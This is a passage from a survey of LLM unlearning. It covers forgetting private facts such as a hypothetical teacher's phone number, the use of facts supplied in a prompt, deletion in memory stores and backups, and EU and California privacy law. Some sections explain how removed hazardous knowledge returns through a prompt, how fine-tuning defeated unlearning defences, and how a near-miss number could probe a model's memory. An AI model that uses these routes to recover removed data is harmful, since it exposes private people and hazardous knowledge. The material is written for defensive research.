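D2F first has a language model split each answer in the forget set into separate facts. It then looks for the smallest set of facts whose removal makes the answer safe, according to an automatic checker. Putting any one of these facts back must make the answer unsafe again. The method replaces these facts with vaguer wording and leaves the rest of the answer unchanged. For example, "a civil engineer" becomes someone who works in a technical field.

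Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains the model to favor the edited answer over the original, with extra weight on the words that differ. Retain terms in the training loss limit other changes to the model. Facts already in the question are not unlearning targets, because Cong and colleagues attribute them to the user rather than to the model's memory.

On TOFU's invented authors, D2F reached a forget rate of 0.89 and a retention rate of 0.92, compared with 0.81 and 0.86 for the same kind of training with the sensitive words blanked out. Vague replacements preserve more of the answer, but they can also leak information. For example, "a technical field" narrows down the father's profession, and replacing a phone number with its area code would be unsafe.

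For the conversation test, Cong and colleagues chose 80 TOFU items that each involved at least two sensitive facts. They turned each question into a dialogue that introduced the sensitive cues one turn at a time, then checked whether the model supplied the missing information. The forget rate fell only from 0.96 for single questions to 0.95 for dialogues. On the material the model was meant to keep, the retention rate stayed at 0.92, but the word-overlap score ROUGE-L fell from 0.92 to 0.82. The model may simply have worded its answers differently. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) notes that such scores can be low when a response states the right fact in other words, and high when it only repeats the question.

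This is encouraging but limited evidence. With 80 items, a change of 0.01 is less than one item, and the test could easily miss a true increase in leakage of a few percentage points. The items were also easier than average, since the forget rate on the full set was only 0.89. Cong and colleagues tested only their own method in dialogue, so it is unclear whether gradient ascent or NPO would have done worse. The simulated user also never objected to a reply or asked the model to reconsider, the moves that recovered so much in Pan and Wang's experiments.

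The forget rate is lenient. It uses the ReLearn criterion from Xu and colleagues, which allows an answer to contain some key terms and counts any answer that contradicts the reference as forgotten. A reply that gave one private fact correctly and got another wrong could therefore count as forgotten, and every item contains at least two private facts. In another test, Cong and colleagues deliberately marked harmless words as sensitive, so the training targeted the wrong content. The forget rate fell only from 0.89 to 0.78. Much of the measured forgetting may therefore come from a general change in how the model answers.

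*Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) describes similar tests of whether a model has forgotten a person. Some prompts imitate a short dialogue and gradually introduce clues to the forgotten person, while others mix that person with someone the model should still know about. A thorough test for Bohm would combine gradual clues with repeated objections and count any reply containing her exact number as a failure.

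### Using a fact the user supplies

In those tests, the model fails if it produces the forgotten fact. But it can also fail by not producing the fact when a user has supplied it. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (Peng, Afshar and colleagues, 2026) defines contextual utility as the ability to use removed knowledge when the prompt explicitly provides it. The paper is concerned with harmless but protected material, such as a book chapter or a user's own records, that a developer may have to remove from the parameters but a user may still paste into a chat.

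They used six unlearning methods to try to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Qwen3-8B, forget 5% of the authors in the TOFU dataset. They then asked the models about those authors, both directly and with the correct answer in the prompt. Another language model judged whether each reply gave the right facts, and its judgments matched a human's on 97.5% of 120 sampled replies.

When the prompt contains the answer, a model only needs to read and restate it, but all six methods impaired this ability. On Gemma-2B-IT, scores fell by 15.5% to 100% relative to the model before unlearning, and on Qwen3-8B the largest fall was also 100%. In one example, the prompt stated that an author grew up in Karachi. After NPO, the model replied that she grew up in Tokyo, and after RMU it repeated meaningless fragments.

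Peng and colleagues attribute the damage to what each method penalises. Gradient ascent alters the internal representations of the words in the forgotten answer, which the model needs when those words appear in a prompt. NPO lowers the probability of the answer, and this effect carries over to prompts that contain it. RMU disrupts the target text whether it appears in a question or in a document from the user.

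Unlike the other methods, UNDIAL trains the model towards adjusted probabilities for the forgotten answers instead of penalising them directly. It preserved contextual utility best but produced the least forgetting.

### A third term in the objective

The usual unlearning objective says nothing about how the model should behave when the target appears in the prompt. Peng and colleagues add a context term that does. They pair each question q in the forget set with a context c that contains the answer, and penalise any difference from the original model:

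C(θ) = average of KL(p_θ(· | q, c) ‖ p₀(· | q, c))

Here p_θ gives the next-token probabilities of the model during unlearning, and p₀ those of the original model. The full objective becomes

L(θ) = L_forget(θ) + λ × L_retain(θ) + λ_c × C(θ)

where λ_c sets the weight of the new term.

Suppose the prompt contains Bohm's number and asks the model to repeat it. The original model gives the first digit, 5, a probability of 0.99, but unlearning has cut this to 0.01. Treating all other tokens as a single alternative, the divergence at this position is

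0.01 × ln(0.01/0.99) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.01) ≈ 4.5

Training lowers this by making 5 likely again, but only after prompts that contain the number. When a user asks for the number without supplying it, the context term adds no penalty, and the forget term keeps the probability of the true digits low. The model can satisfy both terms by copying the number from the prompt instead of recalling it from memory.

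Peng and colleagues added the context term to three methods. Each table cell gives the score without the term and then with it, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model and method | Direct questions (lower is better) | Answer supplied (higher is better) | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, NPO | 0.19 → 0.25 | 0.81 → 0.98 | 0.57 → 0.57 |
| Gemma, RMU | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.00 → 0.99 | 0.60 → 0.57 |
| Gemma, UNDIAL | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.82 → 0.98 | 0.54 → 0.55 |
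| Qwen, NPO | 0.14 → 0.20 | 0.84 → 0.95 | 0.60 → 0.61 |
| Qwen, RMU | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.05 → 0.97 | 0.59 → 0.57 |
| Qwen, UNDIAL | 0.38 → 0.39 | 0.97 → 0.98 | 0.60 → 0.61 |

Average contextual utility rose from 0.54 to 0.98 on Gemma and from 0.62 to 0.97 on Qwen. RMU accounts for most of the increase, since the other methods started at about 0.8 or higher. The results also held on a dataset of sales contracts between companies, where facts are more entangled than in TOFU. For one set of these contracts, the context term raised NPO's score from 0.65 to 1.00 when the answer was supplied.

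In an example with RMU, the model also answered correctly when the researchers reworded the context or when it had to combine several clues. Longer and noisier passages and passages with conflicting statements lowered the scores, but the context term still helped considerably.

The improvement came with weaker forgetting for NPO, whose score on direct questions rose by 0.06 on both models, the most Peng and colleagues allowed when they chose λ_c. That limit might be acceptable for facts about a novelist's themes, but a developer would want a much stricter one for phone numbers. Peng and colleagues also measured forgetting by answer quality without using probabilities, so their results don't show whether an auditor could still find a trace of the removed facts.

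### When Bohm pastes in her own record

Suppose Bohm asks a chatbot that has unlearned her phone number to write a notice for the village shop, and she types in her name, her lesson times and the number, 555-0142. A model with poor contextual utility might fill the notice with gibberish, refuse because the number is private, or print a different number. The wrong number is the most harmful result, because she may not notice it, and a stranger will get the calls.

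Copying a number demands more precision than restating a biography. If the model copies each of the seven digits correctly with probability 0.99, and errors are independent, the whole number is right with probability

0.99⁷ ≈ 0.93

About one notice in 14 would then contain a mistake. The tests by Peng and colleagues use a judge that accepts paraphrases. This suits answers about novelists, but a tester should require an exact match for Bohm.

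Bohm may then ask for a shorter version, a German translation, and a text message to parents. The model should use her number correctly each time, even if she typed it ten turns earlier. Peng and colleagues tested only single questions and left longer conversations to future work. If someone else opens a new chat and asks for her number, the model should be unable to provide it. This boundary is simple when nothing passes between chats, but many chatbots save memories or retrieve documents, and operators have to handle those stores separately.

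Suppose Bohm types 555-0143 by mistake and the model silently corrects it to 555-0142. The notice will be right, but the correction shows that the model still contains the number. Anyone could exploit this by entering a near miss and watching for a correction. The context term might not prevent this, because it trains the model to imitate the original model, which had learned the number, and the training contexts contain only true facts. A developer could add contexts with altered digits and train the model to copy whatever the user typed.

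For the same reason, the model should not confirm a guess. If a user asks whether Bohm's number is 555-0142, the number is already in the prompt, but the user wants to know whether it matches what the model memorized. The model can accept a user-supplied fact for a task without vouching for it.

Testers must also track who introduced a fact. If Bohm's number appears in a reply after she typed it, the model has not leaked anything. An automatic search of whole conversations for 555-0142 would count her notice as a failure, and a developer who tried to fix this supposed leak would damage contextual utility.

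### Why the same ability is unwanted in a hazardous field

A user who supplies Bohm's number and gets it back in a notice has learned nothing new about her. A user who supplies part of a hazardous method may get back something they could not have worked out alone. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, use the term "ununlearning" for bringing removed knowledge back through the prompt. With M for the original model, M̂ for the unlearned one and x for a request about the removed subject, the concern is that

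M̂(explanation + x) ≈ M(x)

In other words, a suitable explanation in the prompt makes the unlearned model respond as if it had never forgotten anything.

In their example, a cat is something with ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a big, striped cat, and a zebra is big and striped and gallops. If a developer removes the concept of a tiger completely, the model still needs "cat", "big" and "striped" for other purposes. A user can therefore define a tiger in one sentence and then ask questions about it. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove those concepts too, and the model could no longer describe zebras.

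The argument applies even to a model retrained from scratch without any mention of tigers. Such a model is the ideal result of unlearning, so a better unlearning method can't solve the problem. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need filters that check prompts and replies, though they expect such filters to be imperfect. They argue this without measuring it, and they explicitly exclude unlearning for privacy.

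*Deep Ignorance* trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data filtered to remove hazardous biology, then tested them on 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models performed well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt, although they had never learned the material. This shows that filtering doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt, but it is weaker evidence about danger, because the researchers had asked for questions that a non-expert could easily answer with the abstract. They also point out that anyone who can find the text with a search tool can read it without the model. The greater concern is a model that can adapt a supplied method or find a mistake in it.

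A method called circuit breaking did block this use of supplied text, and models trained with it resisted answering the biology questions even when given the abstract. The method, which is related to RMU, trains the model so that its activations on harmful text point in a direction unrelated to the original one. However, none of the defences worked when an attacker first trained the model further and then supplied the abstract.

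Whether a model should be able to use supplied facts therefore depends on what it was meant to unlearn. After RMU, Gemma scored zero on questions about invented authors even when given the answers. That failure would make a chatbot useless to Bohm, but it is close to what a developer wants when the supplied text describes how to make a virus more dangerous. The table lists the desired behaviour in four situations.

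| Situation | Private record | Hazardous field |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks without supplying anything | Do not give the record | Do not give the hazardous detail |
| The user supplies the information and asks for help with it | Use it exactly as given | Refuse if the help would make harm easier |
| The user supplies a version with a mistake | Copy it without correcting it from memory | Do not find or correct the mistake |
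| The user then changes the subject | Answer normally | Answer normally |

In Pan and Wang's tests, RMU failed in the last situation, so a method that blocks supplied text should also be tested on what follows that text.

A developer who has to remove both private records and domain knowledge from one model could apply the context term only to the private records, since it acts on chosen examples. But a model that learns to rely on supplied text about people may also rely more on other supplied text, such as a passage about viruses, so the developer would need to test the combination.

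Not every use of hazardous material is harmful. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that an operator could give only trusted users, such as vaccine researchers, access to a database of dual-use knowledge. The model itself would hold none of this knowledge, so its ability to read supplied text would be an advantage. An operator could instead leave the knowledge in the model and use the prompt to specify what to withhold. However, *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (Takashiro et al., 2024) found that models trained to do this still form the correct answer in their middle layers and drop it only at the last layer.

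## Carrying out a deletion request in a deployed chatbot

Suppose Teresa Bohm asks the company behind a chatbot to delete her phone number. The company may have gotten it from a choir page in its training data and from a chat in which Bohm typed it for a notice. The number may also have spread to places she doesn't know about. Changing the model's parameters, often called its weights, addresses only one of these places, the model itself.

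### Where the number may be

Xu and colleagues describe three outcomes that a company might call deletion: removing the information's influence, suppressing an answer, and deleting one stored record, such as a document or a saved note. After a record is deleted, the information in it can still affect what the system says or does.

| Place | What deletion means there | How the number can come back |
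|---|---|---|
| Training data | Removing the number from the choir page and its copies | The next crawl of the web collects the page again |
| Weights | Retraining or unlearning | An older version of the model stays in use, or later training revives the number |
| Search or document index | Removing the passage and rebuilding the index | The page is still online, or an old snapshot replaces the new index |
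| Saved memories | Deleting the note and every summary based on it | The chatbot writes a new note from a surviving summary |
| Chat logs | Deleting the conversation and its backups | The company trains its next model on the logs |
| Output filter | Nothing, since a filter only blocks | A user asks for the number in a form the filter misses |

Xu and colleagues use the term "split forgetting" for cases where one part of a system has lost the information and another still reveals it. In their example, an old address passes from a record into a profile summary, and from there into a cached response, which is a stored answer that the system can reuse. Deleting the record leaves the other two copies in place. They therefore define what a request covers as a union of three sets:

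items to handle = items containing the target ∪ items derived from them ∪ items that could restore either

For Bohm, the first set includes the choir page and her chat, the second includes any summary or cached answer that contains her number, and the third includes last night's backup. The formula doesn't provide a way to find these items, and a company that never recorded which summary came from which chat may be unable to find them.

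The order of the deletion steps matters too. If the company deletes the source an hour before it clears the cache, the chatbot can give out the number for another hour. A server that was offline during the deletion can copy the number back when it reconnects.

Xu and colleagues propose that companies report what percentage of the known routes to the information they have tested, and what percentage of all known routes passed. If the company lists ten routes to Bohm's number, tests eight and finds that seven no longer reveal it, the figures are 80% and 70%. Even two scores of 100% would not prove complete deletion, because the list may be missing a route.

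In one experiment, researchers removed medical information from a model and from an attached memory of 2,000 entries. Searches of the memory then found none of the targeted entries, but the model still answered 73% of the questions about them correctly. It may have worked out some of those answers from general medical knowledge.

### Saved memories

Many chatbots keep notes about users between chats. A language model reads new messages together with related older notes and writes further notes, which the system inserts into later prompts. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) reports a test in which the model wrote 967 notes from 2,795 turns of conversation. If Teresa Bohm deletes the message containing her phone number, a note such as "Teresa teaches piano, phone 555-0142" can remain. The storage software may also keep copies, because deleted rows can stay in unused parts of a database file. One version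 of mem0, a memory program for chatbots, writes the text of a deleted note to a history table.

In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted random codes in 50 chat histories and had the system summarize the chats as key facts. When they deleted the original messages but left the summaries in place, they could still recover 21% of the codes by questioning the chatbot, the same share as when they deleted nothing. The share was low mainly because the summaries often left out the codes, which looked useless. A summary would probably keep a phone number that a user gave as her contact details.

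Deleting or redacting the summaries as well, or rewriting them from the cleaned messages, reduced recovery to zero. Xu and colleagues cite the same study but give about 10% recovery for rewriting.

A search for the full number can also miss it if its parts are stored separately. One note might hold the prefix of Bohm's village and another her last four digits. Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) tested a similar case in *AfterDeleteBench*. Only the parts of a secret code survived deletion, in separate records, along with a public rule for joining them. Three models rebuilt the exact code in 62% to 99% of cases. In another experiment, they deleted the original message but kept a summary that repeated it word for word. A single question then recovered the code in about two thirds of cases, and never from otherwise identical chatbots that had not seen it.

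The researchers recovered nothing after they rebuilt every summary that drew on the deleted message. This worked because they had a complete record of each summary's sources. They also tested a filter that stopped the chatbot from saving a deleted code again, but it could not remove existing copies.

Users can also tell a chatbot to forget something. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 135 such requests on six memory systems and on models that had the whole conversation in their prompt. No system fulfilled more than two requests. The standard was strict, because a system had to withhold the fact under several kinds of indirect questioning, learn a similar fact later, and still answer questions about unrelated facts.

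Most systems also failed when asked directly about facts they had been told to forget. With GPT-5.6-Luna as the model, mem0 passed only 8.5% of these questions. The simplest system could not delete anything and stored the request as another memory, so a user who wrote "please forget that my number is 555-0142" would add another copy of the number.

With the same model, LangMem, which does delete facts, passed 37.9% of these questions but only 20% of the questions about facts it should have kept. It never stored many facts, and it also deleted some that nobody had asked it to delete, including a user's street address.

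Replacing an old fact with a new one worked better. With the two stronger models, every system gave the new value in at least 61.9% of cases. However, the systems often kept the old value too and revealed it when asked indirectly. If Bohm changes her number, the chatbot may learn the new one and still reveal the old one.

### What European law requires

If Bohm lives in the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives her two relevant rights. Article 17 requires a company to erase personal data without undue delay if one of six grounds applies. For the choir page, the most likely ground is that she objects to the company's use of her data and the company has no overriding reason to continue. This right has exceptions, for example for freedom of expression and legal claims. Article 16 requires the company to correct inaccurate data. Under Article 12, the company has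 one month to tell her what it has done, or up to three if requests are complex or numerous.

These duties cover documents, chat logs and saved memories. How far they apply to a trained model is still debated, as Bogen and colleagues point out, although papers on unlearning often assume that they apply. This depends largely on whether the weights contain personal data.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national regulators, said in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and that regulators have to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data from it directly, or obtain it by asking questions, even by accident, is insignificant. Regulators should consider every means someone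 is reasonably likely to use.

This condition must hold for every person whose data the developer used in training, so a good average is not enough. This fits the earlier argument for judging private records by the worst case. The board also tells regulators to consider direct access to the model, so an output filter would do little to make a model anonymous if anyone can download its weights.

If a model is classified as anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, even if the developer trained it unlawfully. If the developer used personal data unlawfully, a regulator can order it to erase part of the dataset or, where that is impossible, the whole dataset or the model. The order must be proportionate, so a regulator is unlikely to order a model erased over one phone number.

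The EDPB also lists voluntary safeguards. A company can wait between collecting data and training on it, so that people can object first. It can let people report memorised data along with the prompts that reveal it, then reproduce the problem and try unlearning. It can also filter outputs or train the model further to try to remove or suppress personal data. These measures can help a company argue that its interests outweigh the risks to individuals, but the opinion doesn't say that any of them satisfies an erasure request.

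### Whether weights contain personal data

Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a 2024 discussion paper that large language models don't contain personal data. In its view, a model stores fragments of words and the statistical relations between them, which are not information about a person. People's rights would then apply to a chatbot's prompts and answers but not to the underlying model. An industry coalition objected to a California bill on related grounds. In a letter published by the trade association CCIA (2024), it called treating AI systems as a format for personal information inaccurate and misleading.

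The EDPB answers that information can relate to a person even if only a machine can read it. A compressed file contains no readable phone number either, but software can restore one. The recovery tests support this view for random numbers that a model outputs and that were not in its prompt.

However, this reasoning applies only to records that someone can extract. For many people in the training data, a model may hold only a general pattern of names and numbers. Whether data can be extracted therefore varies by record, while the legal classification has to cover the whole model. More records may also become extractable as methods improve, and the EDPB asks regulators to take technological developments into account.

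California addressed the question by looking at what a system can output. One version of its bill, AB 1008, listed "the model weights of artificial neural networks" among the formats in which personal information can exist, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. By July 2024, the bill instead named AI systems "capable of outputting personal information", according to a memo from the state's privacy agency, CPPA (2024). Francis, Do and Gray report in *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?* that the governor signed it with this wording that September. The change may matter for filters, because a company could argue that a system with a reliable filter is no longer capable of outputting Bohm's number, even if the weights still hold it.

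The California law would help Bohm less than this definition suggests. Its right to deletion applies to information that a business collected from the person making the request, so it would cover the number she typed into the chat but probably not the copy from the choir page. It also excludes publicly available information.

### The fine that a court set aside

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. Among other things, it found that the company had not shown a legal basis for training ChatGPT's models on personal data. On 18 March 2026, a Rome court (Tribunale di Roma, 2026) annulled the decision because the Garante was no longer the competent authority.

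Under the GDPR, a company with its main European office in one member state deals mainly with that state's regulator. The Garante opened its case in January 2024, and the Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary that February. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before then. The court disagreed, relying on an earlier EDPB opinion that a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless a final decision already exists. It added that the competent regulator should be identified before anyone has to assess the nature of a violation.

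The court did not rule on OpenAI's nine other objections, including the one about the legal basis for training, so the judgment leaves open whether the training was lawful, whether weights contain personal data, and what a developer must do to erase them. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that enforcement has produced one fine, which did not stand. For OpenAI, these questions now fall mainly to the Irish regulator, which had also requested the EDPB's opinion on AI models.

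### What companies do with requests

OpenAI introduced a form in 2023 for people who want their personal data removed from ChatGPT's answers. The form asks for prompts that bring up the data, so Bohm would first have to find one that makes the chatbot reveal her number. OpenAI says it weighs privacy against the public's access to information.

Correcting an error in a chatbot's answers can be harder than blocking it. In April 2024 the privacy organisation noyb filed a complaint on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said that it could not correct the date and could block it only by blocking all other information about the person.

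Companies distinguish between future and past training on chats. When Anthropic began asking users in August 2025 for permission to train on their chats, it explained that withdrawing permission would stop future use but would not remove the chats from models already trained. A company may also have to keep what a user has deleted. For several months in 2025, a US court order in a copyright case brought by The New York Times required OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including deleted ones.

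### Blocking a name

In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off with an error whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. A few other names had the same effect, including Brian Hood and Jonathan Turley. ChatGPT had falsely said that Hood, an Australian mayor, went to prison for bribery, and it had invented a harassment accusation against Turley, an American law professor. OpenAI's developer API still produced these names, which suggests that the block was in a filter around the model.

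A name filter works immediately and blocks both leaked facts and any false story the model might generate about the person. That makes it suitable for an emergency, such as a defamatory claim that keeps returning in new forms.

The filter also affects everyone else with the same name. A teacher called David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to write his CV, and a colleague could not have asked it to summarise a list of staff that included him. Someone could also put a blocked name on a web page to stop the chatbot from summarising it. Blocking Bohm's name would prevent the chatbot from writing her notice, a loss of contextual utility.

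Blocking the digits 555-0142 would be more precise. The filter should act only when the number appears with Bohm's name, because someone in another area may have the same seven digits, and only when the user has not supplied it. It would also have to recognise the number in other written forms.

To block a number, the company has to keep some record of it. Saleh and colleagues' memory filter used a keyed hash, a code computed from the information with a secret key. The company could store this code instead of Bohm's number, but anyone with the key could still find the number by trying all ten million possibilities. The method also recognises only exact matches.

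### Why a field of knowledge is different

Nobody has a legal right to have virology removed from a chatbot, so the developer usually decides what to remove and has no one-month deadline.

Even after a model has unlearned material, a search tool or an uploaded document can put it back into the prompt. The developer therefore has to restrict the chatbot's sources and answers as well as the model. Deleting papers from the developer's own index helps only if the search tool can't fetch them from elsewhere.

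A developer may also want to keep the knowledge available to vetted users, through an unrestricted version of the model or a separate database like the one suggested for vaccine researchers. Both options require the developer to keep what it removed from the public version. In Bohm's case, the original model would be a leftover copy that could undo the deletion of her number. Limiting access to a few employees would reduce her risk, but the company would still have the number she asked it to erase.

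Keeping an old version of the model is also risky if outsiders can obtain it. Xu and colleagues note that comparing a model before and after unlearning can expose what the developer removed. The comparison could reveal a person's deleted number or the fact that she asked for its removal. This matters less for domain knowledge, since the comparison would mostly reveal the subject, which the developer may have announced anyway.

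### Requests that keep arriving

Restricting a field may take a few large updates, but requests from individuals never stop. Each update can damage the model a little, and the damage can add up. If every update cost 0.1% of the model's remaining ability, then after 1,000 updates it would have

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

of its original ability. The real loss depends on the method and need not accumulate this steadily, but a test after a single request would not detect the problem.

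Later updates can also bring back what earlier ones removed, so the company has to keep retesting old requests. If it handles n requests one by one and retests all the earlier ones each time, the number of tests is

1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2

For 1,000 requests, this comes to 500,500 tests. If the company instead processes the requests in 12 equal monthly batches, it needs about 6,500. One test of a phone number may require thousands of replies, as the calculation for rare leaks showed. At 3,000 replies per test, batching would reduce the total from about 1.5 billion replies to fewer than 20 million.

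Some methods avoid repeated changes to the main model. Xu and colleagues describe O³, which stores its updates in small added components and uses a detector to control when they are active. O³ preserved the model's other abilities better than the methods its developers compared it with. But the detector and added components take up storage and computing time, and forgetting depends on the detector recognising the question.

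The company also has to check who is asking. Xu and colleagues warn that malicious requests can make a model forget too much or weaken its refusal of harmful requests. A rival piano teacher might ask the company to remove the number that Bohm advertises to parents. Requiring proof of identity helps, but Bohm must then hand over more personal data to have some deleted.

The company could handle the request in stages. It could use a filter to block Bohm's number within days and delete her chats, memories and their summaries within the month. It could then include her number in the next batch of unlearning and leave it out of the next model's training data. The company would have to keep the filter in place until it had withdrawn every older version of the model that might still hold the number.
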